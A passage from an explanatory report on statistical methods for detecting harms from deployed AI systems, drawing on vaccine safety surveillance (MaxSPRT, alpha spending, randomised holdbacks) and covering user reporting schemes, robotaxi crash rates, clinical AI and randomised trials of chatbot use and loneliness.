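| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
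| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

When reporting tracked harm, raising $\beta$ from 1.2 to 1.8 made the alarm about 26 times slower, and in one of the 100 runs there was still no alarm after 40,000 reports. As $\beta$ rises, the gap between a group's actual share of reports and the permitted share shrinks, and a smaller gap takes more data to confirm. The paper recommends starting with a low $\beta$, then rerunning the test on the same reports with higher values. This doesn't add false alarms, because the procedure is equivalent to keeping a lower confidence limit, valid at all times, on the group's over-representation.

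The groups flagged by the betting test had suffered more harm than the theorem guaranteed. When groups with less harm tended to report more readily, one group reported 2.7 times as readily as average, so even $\beta = 1.8$ guaranteed a relative risk of only $1.8/2.7 = 0.67$. The flagged groups averaged 1.76. The count test with the narrow margin did worse in one setting, at $\beta = 1.6$, where it raised an alarm after an average of only 271 reports and the flagged groups had a relative risk of 1.05. These results come from data already known to contain large disparities, so they don't show how often uneven reporting would cause an alarm when every group fared equally well.

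### Collecting reports about AI systems

The test is part of a wider scheme that Dai and Raji proposed with other colleagues in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Anyone affected by a particular AI system, including relatives of its users, can report a bad experience. An administrator decides beforehand which patterns will lead to action, then pools the reports over time. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. The researchers found no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

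Unlike an ordinary complaints desk, the scheme pools reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the bureau's database, but the paper reports no known enforcement that resulted. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for side effects that occur too often across all reports. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a city where complaints about an algorithm's decisions went to each case's caseworker. Nobody tracked error rates, so the city could have resolved every complaint and still missed a systematic fault.

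Two projects show what pooled reports can achieve. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers with Mozilla's RegretsReporter browser extension reported YouTube videos they wished they hadn't seen. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm. The pay data that FairFare collected from rideshare drivers helped them organise and contributed to legislation.

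In a small trial with medical AI, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) also analysed feedback on software that writes up doctors' appointments, in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*. Physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%. The largest group of safety comments (72) concerned medication, such as wrong drug names or doses. But only 55 of the 470 physicians commented at all, and one submitted 151 comments. A cluster of complaints about sleep medicine seems to come from a single specialist. This is a serious problem for the group test, which treats reports as independent. One persistent doctor could make a specialty look badly served, so it would be safer to count each person once.

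Social media posts can serve as reports when no formal channel exists. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran sequential tests on 137,154 usable posts from three years of a Reddit forum. The test for posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist would have raised an alarm on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI's sycophantic update. However, the researchers chose this topic with hindsight, as with myocarditis. The test also depended on how well the software recognised such posts, and the categories it had learned from the forum's first months never produced an alarm. An alarm would have shown growing interest in AI therapy rather than growing harm. About a fifth of the therapy posts described a personal experience of ChatGPT's positive impact.

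### What would make people report

For a purpose-built channel to work, people have to find it and think it worth using. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and one form had 53 fields. Reporters wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields that can send one report to several organisations. The group test also requires reporters to say which groups they belong to, and people who want to stay anonymous may not want to give their age or race.

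To report harm, people also need to believe that someone will listen. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companions said that platforms had deflected or ignored their reports of harm, or blamed them for it. One said a lead developer had told users that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting* suggests putting a report button next to each interaction, paying for reports that turn out to be right, showing people others' reports, and telling them what changed as a result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds legal safe harbours for those who report. Any of these could change who reports. If a charity advertises the channel mainly to teenagers, their reports will rise without any change in harm, and the team's assumed value of $b$ will be too low. Payment and publicity could also attract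 false reports, including organised campaigns against a product.

The law gives people little help. The EU's AI Act lets citizens complain to the authorities that supervise products on the market, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that they have no right to sue under it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most AI deployments worldwide were still outside any incident-reporting framework in May 2026.

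A developer can run the test most easily because it knows each group's share of its users and the date of every update. It can also withdraw a bad update, but it can ignore the results or keep them private. An outside group can publish the results and put pressure on the developer, though it may have to estimate the shares and often depends on donations. One outside tool, UberCheats, a browser extension that gig workers used to check an algorithm's calculations, no longer exists.

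## Comparing observed harm with an expected rate

Reports of harm depend on somebody deciding to complain. *Active surveillance* avoids this by following a known group of people, such as the members of a health plan. A monitoring team records who used the product, counts everyone in the group who later has a particular illness or accident, and compares the total with the number expected without the product. The count includes cases the product didn't cause, so the result depends heavily on how accurate the expected number is.

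### How US vaccine monitors came to test every week

The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) began in 1990 as a partnership between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and four health plans. It links each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes two scandals that created demand for faster checks. In late 1998, US infants began receiving Rotashield, a new rotavirus vaccine. By July 1999, voluntary reports suggested that it could cause intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. Later studies found that the risk was more than 20 times higher in the two weeks after vaccination. Over 500,000 infants had received the vaccine by the time it left the market. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market in 2004, and some researchers argue that its danger to the heart had been visible for up to four years.

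In 2003 the VSD team replayed old records as though they were arriving week by week and ran Wald's sequential test on them. According to Suling and Pigeot, the test raised an alarm for Rotashield after 2,589 doses.

A second replay, comparing an old whooping-cough vaccine made from whole bacteria with a newer one made from purified parts, gave the wrong result at first. Earlier trials had led the team to expect fewer seizures with the newer vaccine, but the records seemed to show more. Recorded seizures had been rising for years, probably because the health plans were getting better at collecting data, and the newer vaccine came into use when the recorded rate was higher. For example, if a vaccine cuts the true risk by 20% while the share of seizures recorded rises by 50%, the recorded risk goes up by 20%. The newer vaccine looked safer after the researchers corrected for the trend. They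 knew to look for a mistake because they had chosen a case with a known answer, but a team monitoring a new product doesn't have one.

Speed was also less impressive in a later replay. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) found that weekly tests would have raised an alarm about Rotashield in May 1999, after 16 weeks. Voluntary reports were drawing attention to the problem at about the same time. The VSD's health plans covered only about 1.7% of US children under six, while anyone in the country could send a voluntary report.

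### Letting the data choose the size of the rise

Wald's test compares "no change" with a single relative risk, and the VSD researchers had little basis for choosing one. When they tested a new combination vaccine for both a 20% rise and a doubling, they got opposite results. Suppose a team sees 120 cases where it expected 100. The log-likelihood ratio is $120\ln 1.2 - 20 = +1.9$ for a 20% rise and $120\ln 2 - 100 = -16.8$ for a doubling. A team that tests only for a doubling would take these data as strong evidence of no change.

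Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the project, developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, to solve this. Suppose a team has observed $c$ cases and would expect $\mu$ without any added risk. If cases follow a Poisson distribution, the log-likelihood ratio for a relative risk $RR$ is

$$c\ln RR - (RR-1)\mu.$$

Its slope with respect to $RR$ is $c/RR - \mu$, which is zero when $RR = c/\mu$. So the relative risk that fits best is simply observed cases divided by expected cases. Putting it back into the formula gives

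$$LLR = c\ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c-\mu),$$

and the test sets the score to zero whenever $c$ is below $\mu$.

With 3 expected cases, 8 observed cases give a score of 2.85 and 10 give 5.04. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) lists the exact critical values that a score must reach to raise an alarm. If the team accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and plans to stop monitoring once the expected count reaches 10, the critical value is 3.47. With 3 expected cases, an alarm would therefore require at least 9 observed cases, which give a score of 3.89.

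The team has to choose an end point because the MaxSPRT score, like an ordinary test repeated every week, would eventually cross any fixed threshold. Longer surveillance needs only a slightly higher threshold. The threshold is 2.85 for a plan that ends at 1 expected case, 3.95 for 100 and 4.32 for 1,000.

Early in monitoring, two cases can trigger an alarm. When the VSD monitored a new meningococcal vaccine, the team expected 0.083 cases of low platelet count by week 12 and saw one. A second case would have raised the score to 4.45, above the critical value of 2.86. Kulldorff and Silva recommend waiting for at least four cases before raising an alarm. This can also shorten the average time to an alarm, because ruling out the earliest alarms allows a lower threshold later. In a plan that ends at 20 expected cases, requiring at least six cases instead of one raises power from 92% to 95% for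 detecting a doubled rate and slightly shortens that average time.

### Spending the false-alarm limit

*Alpha spending* means deciding in advance how much of alpha, the permitted chance of a false alarm, to use at each look at the data. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example with two looks and a total alpha of 5%, up to half of which can be used at the first look. The example compares the 28 days after a vaccination with the following 56 days in the same people. If the vaccine doesn't affect the risk, each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in the first 28 days.

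By the first look there have been four cases. The chance that all four fall in the first 28 days is $(1/3)^4$, or 1.2%, and the chance that at least three do is 11%. The limit for this look is 2.5%, so only four out of four can trigger an alarm. Whatever the first look doesn't use carries over. Three more cases arrive before the second look, and an alarm now needs at least five of the seven to fall in the first 28 days. That brings the total chance of a false alarm to 4.9%. (The calculation assumes that nobody later corrects the records, which is often untrue.)

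Each early look uses up some of the limit. In the example with 3 expected cases, a team that first looked at that point would have a critical value of 2.48 instead of 3.47, and 8 cases would be enough for an alarm. But Kulldorff and Silva advise against waiting on purpose, because the delay usually adds more time than the lower threshold saves. Silva and Kulldorff compare continuous and periodic testing and likewise conclude that monitors should get data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive.

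### When the expected rate is itself a guess

The ordinary MaxSPRT treats $\mu$ as known exactly. A conditional version, which Suling and Pigeot describe, treats it as an estimate from past data. If there were $c$ cases in a past period of length $T_h$ and $k$ cases in a monitored period of length $T_s$, the score becomes

$$c\ln\frac{c/T_h}{r} + k\ln\frac{k/T_s}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{c+k}{T_h+T_s},$$

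where $r$ is the rate in both periods combined. As before, the score counts only if the rate has gone up.

Suppose the assistant had 20 reports in the ten weeks before an update and 16 in the four weeks after it. If the team is certain that the old average was two a week, it expects 8 reports after the update, and the score is 3.1. The conditional version gives 2.0 because it allows for the possibility that the old average was higher. With 104 reports from a full year before the update, the conditional score is 2.8. The conditional version has its own critical values, and Silva and Maro prefer it when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group the team plans to monitor.

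### Choosing a comparison

Comparing with historical rates takes the fewest cases to raise an alarm, which makes it attractive for very rare illnesses. The comparison fails when the illness, or the way doctors record it, changes over time.

A *concurrent* comparison uses people who didn't get the product during the same period. In the meningococcal study, Lieu and colleagues matched vaccinated adolescents with others who had a routine check-up without that vaccine. This design removes the effect of trends over time but needs more cases. If the groups are equal in size and the vaccine is harmless, each case is equally likely to occur in either group, so four cases out of four would be in the vaccinated group 6% of the time by chance. The VSD's test for facial paralysis needed five cases in the vaccinated group and none among the controls to signal possible harm. The groups may also differ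 in health. The vaccinated group had 12 seizures and the control group had 20. Nobody thought the vaccine prevented seizures, so the gap could be due to chance or to such a difference.

*Self-controlled* comparisons, like the 28-day example, compare each person with themselves at another time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as poverty or chronic illness. The method works only if the harm comes soon after exposure and the added risk then passes.

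Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 vaccine studies from 2018 to 2024 for the drug company Pfizer. Fourteen used historical rates, eight used concurrent groups, and six used more than one kind of comparison.

### What the vaccine systems have found

The VSD began weekly monitoring in 2005. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of this monitoring, which tracked five to seven outcomes for each of five vaccines. The tests raised ten alarms, nine of which turned out to be false.

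Chance can't explain most of them. Five vaccines with up to seven outcomes make at most 35 combinations. With a 5% limit for each, chance would produce about two false alarms, or perhaps four if the team tested every combination against two comparison groups. Yih and colleagues list other causes, including imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded illnesses, and unsuitable comparison groups. A sequential test controls only the false alarms that come from chance and repeated looks. The remaining bias may cause many false alarms, according to OHDSI's *Vaccine Surveillance Method in Observational Data*. Researchers can measure it with negative controls, which are outcomes that the product shouldn't affect.

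The confirmed alarm was about a vaccine that combined protection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in one injection. Young children who got it were about twice as likely to have a seizure 7–10 days later as children who got the same protection in two injections (relative risk 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). The CDC then recommended separate injections for the first dose unless parents preferred the combined one.

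Davis counts the absence of an alarm as another success. In 2005, voluntary reports linked the meningococcal vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The VSD found no increase, which reassured officials, and vaccination continued. But this was weak evidence, because even after two years and 120,000 doses, the VSD expected only 0.18 cases and saw none. By the rule of three, seeing none is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3 cases per 120,000 doses, or a relative risk of about 17. Davis acknowledges that a firm answer needed a much larger study.

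#### COVID-19 vaccines in Korea and the United States

*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replayed Korea's vaccination campaign month by month, using records on more than 43 million people. The earliest alarm for myocarditis came on 30 September 2021, for people aged 18–39 who had received mRNA vaccines. Eleven cases had followed a first dose, compared with about 1.6 expected. Korea's disease agency recognised the link on 14 March 2022, five and a half months later. There were no alarms for heart attacks or an unrelated bowel condition.

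A live system might have gained less than five and a half months. Doctors in Korea had already heard about myocarditis from other countries and may have diagnosed it more readily, which would have strengthened the alarm. Insurance claims can take three months or more to become available, although the study tried to allow for delays. The study also raised alarms for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, but the agency had accepted that link from the start.

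Hu, Shoaibi and colleagues monitored 4.1 million vaccinated children in the United States for the FDA (*Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, 2024). They ran monthly tests on 15 outcomes, and two raised alarms. One was myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle or the lining around it) in 12- to 17-year-olds, a risk that other research had already established. The other was seizures in children aged two to five.

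The seizure alarm depended on which year supplied the expected rate. Hu and colleagues had used 2020, when seizures were unusually rare. The rate was 1.7 to 1.9 times as high in 2019 and 2.2 to 2.4 times as high in 2022. With the 2022 rate, the alarm disappeared for both vaccines. With the 2019 rate, it remained for Moderna's vaccine in two of the three databases. The analyses counted the same 72 seizures in vaccinated children, and a strict 1% limit on false alarms for each test did not prevent the results from changing with the baseline.

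Other alarms have disappeared too. Jeong and colleagues mention a US study of people over 65 in which an alarm for heart attacks disappeared after the researchers adjusted for trends and pandemic-era rates. Gandhi and colleagues describe a fivefold rise in Guillain-Barré syndrome that appeared early in the use of the shingles vaccine Shingrix but did not last. Surveillance can also miss a risk at first. The VSD's initial analyses of COVID-19 vaccines raised no alarms, and only extended studies found the myocarditis risk in younger adults. An overall success rate is hard to calculate because 12 of the 18 studies in Gandhi and colleagues' review reported no rigorous follow-up of their alarms.

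Suling and Pigeot describe a test on ordinary drugs that replayed six years of data on about eight million people. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two harmless ones. But Gandhi and colleagues found no published study from 2018 to 2024 that applied weekly or monthly monitoring of this kind to anything except vaccines. They give two reasons. A vaccination happens on a known date and most of its side effects appear soon afterwards, while a drug may take years to cause harm. Vaccines also reach large numbers of healthy people quickly.

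### Robotaxis come closest

A robotaxi operator such as Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, each crash happens at a definite moment, and the crash rate of human drivers can serve as the expected rate. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. A fleet that has driven 3 million miles would then be expected to have 3 injury crashes. If it had 10, the score would be 5.04, which would trigger an alarm.

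The human rate is open to dispute, however. A national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and motorway driving, while a robotaxi may drive mostly in a crowded city centre. If the fleet's streets are 50% more dangerous than average, the expected number of crashes rises to 4.5, and the score for 10 crashes falls to 2.5, which is too low to raise an alarm. Human drivers also don't report every minor collision to the police, while a robotaxi's sensors may record all of them, so comparing minor crashes can make the robotaxi look worse than it is. Comparing serious injuries is fairer because they are harder to leave out of the records. Outsiders can count crashes in public records such as California's collision reports, but they also need to know how many miles the fleet drove.

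A human benchmark is also poor at detecting a bad software update. Suppose a fleet normally has 0.2 injury crashes per million miles and an update triples that to 0.6. The cars would still crash less often than people do, so the score would probably stay at or near zero. The operator needs a second test that compares the fleet with its own record. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, the operator would expect 0.8 injury crashes a week at the normal rate. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, the second test would detect the tripling after about three weeks on average.

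Even a large fleet is too small to reveal a rise in deaths quickly. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, the operator of the same fleet would need more than three years on average to detect a death rate twice as high. The operator has to watch injuries, or proxy signals such as hard braking, and assume that they rise and fall with deaths.

### Clinical AI with access to patient records

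Hospitals could monitor medical AI much as vaccines are monitored if they logged which patients it had been used on. For example, if one patient in 10,000 normally goes to an emergency department with a drug reaction within a week of a doctor's appointment, a hospital group that uses AI software to write up 50,000 appointments a month would expect five such visits a month. If it monitored for four months, it would have a 94% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and detection would take about six weeks on average.

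The VSD is a practical model for sharing the data. Each health plan keeps its patients' records behind its own firewall and sends out weekly counts by age and sex, with only five to ten variables. Davis warns against adding the extra detail that researchers always want, because the weekly files soon become too expensive to produce.

The recording problem could be worse than it was for vaccines, because the software may change the records. If it writes fuller notes than doctors did, recorded drug reactions will rise even if patients are no worse off. It could also hide a real rise by leaving reactions out. Hospitals would do better to count outcomes that the software doesn't write down, such as blood test results and admissions. They could also introduce the software in some clinics before others and compare the two groups over the same period.

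### Who could do this for chatbots

Chatbot developers don't know which users fell ill, and hospitals don't know which patients used the chatbot. Korea solved a similar problem by linking a national vaccination register to insurance claims held by a different body. A health plan that gives its members a chatbot could link records of chatbot use to health records itself. For a general assistant, the most likely approach is probably for a trusted third party to match consenting users' accounts with their health records and release only counts. Users who consent may differ from those who don't, and the developer would have to hand over data that could embarrass it.

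Even with perfect links, the harm might be hard to see among all the other cases. In the assistant example, two reports a week corresponded to about 33 people a week going to hospital because they followed its advice. Suppose that 1,000 of its users go to hospital each week because of their medication, including those 33. An update that doubles the harm raises the total to 1,033, an increase about as large as the usual random variation from week to week. Even if the team knew the expected rate exactly, an alarm would take between five and six weeks. The CUSUM on complaints took about as long despite having far fewer cases, because people who complain have already picked out the cases they blame on the assistant. Active surveillance would also be much more sensitive to errors in the expected rate. An expected rate that was 3% too low would look just like the harmful update, and Hu and colleagues'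 rates for seizures more than doubled between 2020 and 2022.

Comparing users with themselves at other times has a different weakness. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill or in distress, so heavy use could come before a crisis it didn't cause. Drug researchers call this protopathic bias. Suling and Pigeot describe a check that compares prescriptions before and after the event. If prescriptions rise afterwards, doctors are probably using the drug to treat the problem. A rise in chatbot use after a crisis would similarly suggest that people were turning to the chatbot because of their distress, though it could also have made things worse.

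### What frequent updates do to the expected rate

Frequent updates leave each version with few reports, which weakens this method as it does complaint ratios. The table applies Kulldorff and Silva's figures to the assistant with two reports a week. Each version has a 5% limit on false alarms, and an alarm requires at least three reports.

| Time each version is in use | Expected reports | Power for a 50% rise | Power for a doubling | Power for a tripling |
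|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 | 16% | 32% | 65% |
| 5 weeks | 10 | 32% | 73% | 99% |
| 10 weeks | 20 | 49% | 94% | over 99% |
| 25 weeks | 50 | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

With weekly updates, the developer would miss two out of three doublings and still have two or three false alarms a year. These figures also depend on the baseline being known. By Silva and Maro's rule of five, the developer needs at least 25 weeks of history to treat the expected rate as known for a version in use for five weeks. That history would cover five earlier versions, which may not have been equally safe.

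Using only the previous version as the baseline can hide a slow rise in harm. If each monthly update makes harm 5% more common, no single comparison will show much, but after a year harm will be about 80% more common. A fixed baseline from a year ago would reveal the rise, but the difference would also reflect changes in who uses the assistant and what they ask.

Keeping a random group of users on the old version would solve both problems if the group is large enough. With an even split, the test for over-represented groups took about 18 weeks to detect a doubling. With only 10% of users on the old version, it would take about a year, because that group sends in only one report every five weeks. Detecting a tripling would take about six weeks with an even split, so a developer that updates monthly would have to keep some users two versions behind to detect even that.

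## Finding harms that no single conversation shows

Some harms give users nothing to report on any particular day, and each conversation may look acceptable by itself. For example, someone may gradually stop seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company, an assistant may recommend ending relationships slightly too often, or a small group may get slightly worse answers than everyone else. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that dependence and loss of skill build up over months, so checking the model's content before release could never detect them. If that is right, a developer has to compare groups of users, ideally groups that differ only in which version of the model they got.

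### What an average hides

Suppose an update triples the rate of some harm for 1% of users and changes nothing for the rest. If a share $s$ of users has relative risk $RR$, and these users were average before, the overall rate is multiplied by

$$1 + s(RR-1) = 1 + 0.01 \times 2 = 1.02.$$

A tripling for 1% of users therefore looks like a 2% rise, which an ordinary change in the user base could easily produce.

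The table shows how many users a comparison would need if the outcome normally affects 0.15% of them, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. It uses the same formula as the sycophancy example, with a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Users compared | Rise to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 1.1 million |
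| Everyone | 2% | 26 million |
| Only the affected 1% | Tripling | 5,200 |

A developer would need about 520,000 users to find 5,200 who belong to the affected 1%, a fiftieth of the 26 million it would need if it compared everyone. But it has to know which 1% to look at. If it checks 100 groups and divides the 5% false-positive limit among them, it needs about 12,400 people from each, which is still manageable for a large product.

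Grouping users by age and sex may miss the people an update harms. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, so heavy users are an obvious group to check. The developer should identify them by how much they used the product before the update, because the update may change usage.

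### Keeping some users on the old version

Software companies already assign users to versions at random to catch bugs. In a canary test, a company gives a new version to a small random set of users and withdraws it if they get more errors than users on the old version. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes such tests at streaming companies like Netflix. In a staggered release, the company moves users to the new version in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10% to everyone. A randomised holdback keeps a random group on the old version after everyone else has moved, which gives slower harms time to appear.

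Like the earlier comparison of two halves of an assistant's users, these tests don't need an expected rate. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, explain why with an example from Wald, in which an old and a modified gun fire at a target at the same moment. Gusts of wind change the chance of a hit from one shot to the next, but they affect both guns equally. Holidays and news stories can affect two versions of an app in the same way. If group $i$ has a share $\rho_i$ of the users and its version multiplies the rate of harm by $r_i$, the probability that the next harmful event comes from that group is

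$$\frac{\rho_i r_i}{\sum_j \rho_j r_j}.$$

The part of the rate that changes over time cancels out. With an even split between two equally safe versions, each event is equally likely to come from either one.

Lindon and Malek's sequential test bets against the fair coin. In its simplest form, it spreads the bet evenly over every possible bias. After $a$ events in the new version's group and $b$ in the old one's, the evidence is

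$$E = 2^{a+b}\,\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}.$$

The alarm threshold for a 5% limit is again 20. With 60 events under the new version and 30 under the old, $E$ is 20.2, which is just enough to raise an alarm. The group test in the earlier example needed only about 53 reports to detect a doubling, because it used the best bet for a rise of that size. The even bet also does poorly on small changes. To detect a 10% rise in the 0.15% outcome, it would typically need about 2 million users per group, roughly twice as many as a test run only once. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the bet on small changes when the team expects them.

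A company with 800 million weekly users could keep 1% of them on the old version and detect a rise of just under 3% in this outcome, using a single test at the 5% significance level. A company with 500,000 users, split evenly between the old and new versions, could detect only a rise of about 20% or more.

People join a staggered release on different dates, and some outcomes take weeks to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) estimates how many outcomes would have occurred by today if everyone enrolled had got the new version, and how many if everyone had got the old one. With an even split, each estimate is twice the group's count, so 300 crises in one group and 250 in the other become 600 and 500. The method calculates limits for each total that hold at all times, then combines them to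 compare the versions. The comparison can change over time. For example, a new version that only brings forward crises that would have happened anyway looks harmful at first, but later looks no worse than the old one.

### The OpenAI–MIT trial

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode for ChatGPT that sighed and paused for breath. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, outside testers thanked it more often than they thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so its safety researchers set up a trial with the MIT Media Lab.

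*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

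The assigned conditions made little difference. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than those assigned text. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their topics. The coefficients for loneliness were at most 0.04, while participants' starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

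But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, which ranged from about one minute a day to 28. People whose lives were getting lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison between voice and text, because people with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day on ChatGPT, against 4.4 for text. If a voice harms people by keeping them talking longer, comparing people with equal use leaves out that harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the small overall fall in loneliness came from ChatGPT or from the time of year.

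Random assignment helped correct the impression that voice conversations are more emotional than text ones. Phang and colleagues found that in ordinary use, most of their classifiers for emotional content flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. In the trial, however, text conversations were more emotional. The two analyses counted flags differently, but a likely reason for the reversal is that people outside the trial use text for work and choose voice when they want to chat.

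Some of OpenAI's staff considered this study too small and not rigorous enough, and the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for the break reminders they had suggested. The critics were right that the study couldn't show that heavy use causes loneliness. It was also far too small to measure crises, since an outcome that affects 0.15% of people would be expected in only one or two of its 981 participants. But OpenAI could have tested a reminder without settling these questions, by showing it to a random half of the users in very long sessions and comparing the two halves. That test could have included far more people than the study did.

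### Later trials

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the chatbot's behaviour. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

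The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who tested only first impressions would have greatly overestimated their lasting appeal. People given these versions also became more attached, scoring about 6 points higher for sadness at the end of conversations, but were no better off emotionally or socially. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency, but two trends in a person's ratings are not enough to diagnose it.

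Comparing versions of a chatbot can't reveal a harm that all of them cause, so detecting one requires a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either talk with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a smaller effect.

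People who have never used AI are getting harder to find, so the latest trial asked regular users to stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group met more people face to face. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

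The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an effect three times as large, and effects that only just reach significance in small trials are often overestimates. Participants also knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results.

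The trial also casts some doubt on the OpenAI–MIT study's finding about heavy use. People who had spent more time with AI each day gained no more from giving it up than lighter users did, as we would expect if lonely people simply use chatbots more. But people who had held their accounts longest did gain more.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites one trial in which sycophantic advice weakened people's intentions to act considerately towards others, and another in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. A small change in common advice is much easier to detect than a rare crisis. If one version recommends a break-up in 20% of conversations about relationship trouble and the next does so in 21%, no one could see the difference in a single conversation, but comparing about 26,000 such conversations from each version would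 reveal it.

### Summarising millions of conversations

A developer can test for a tilt in advice only after someone has thought of it. To find patterns that nobody has thought to look for, Anthropic built Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It groups conversations in four steps:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
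2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A language model reads samples from each group, writes a title and description, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy.

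Clio also discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Staff see the descriptions without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The minimum group size protects privacy but can also hide a harm that has affected only a few people.

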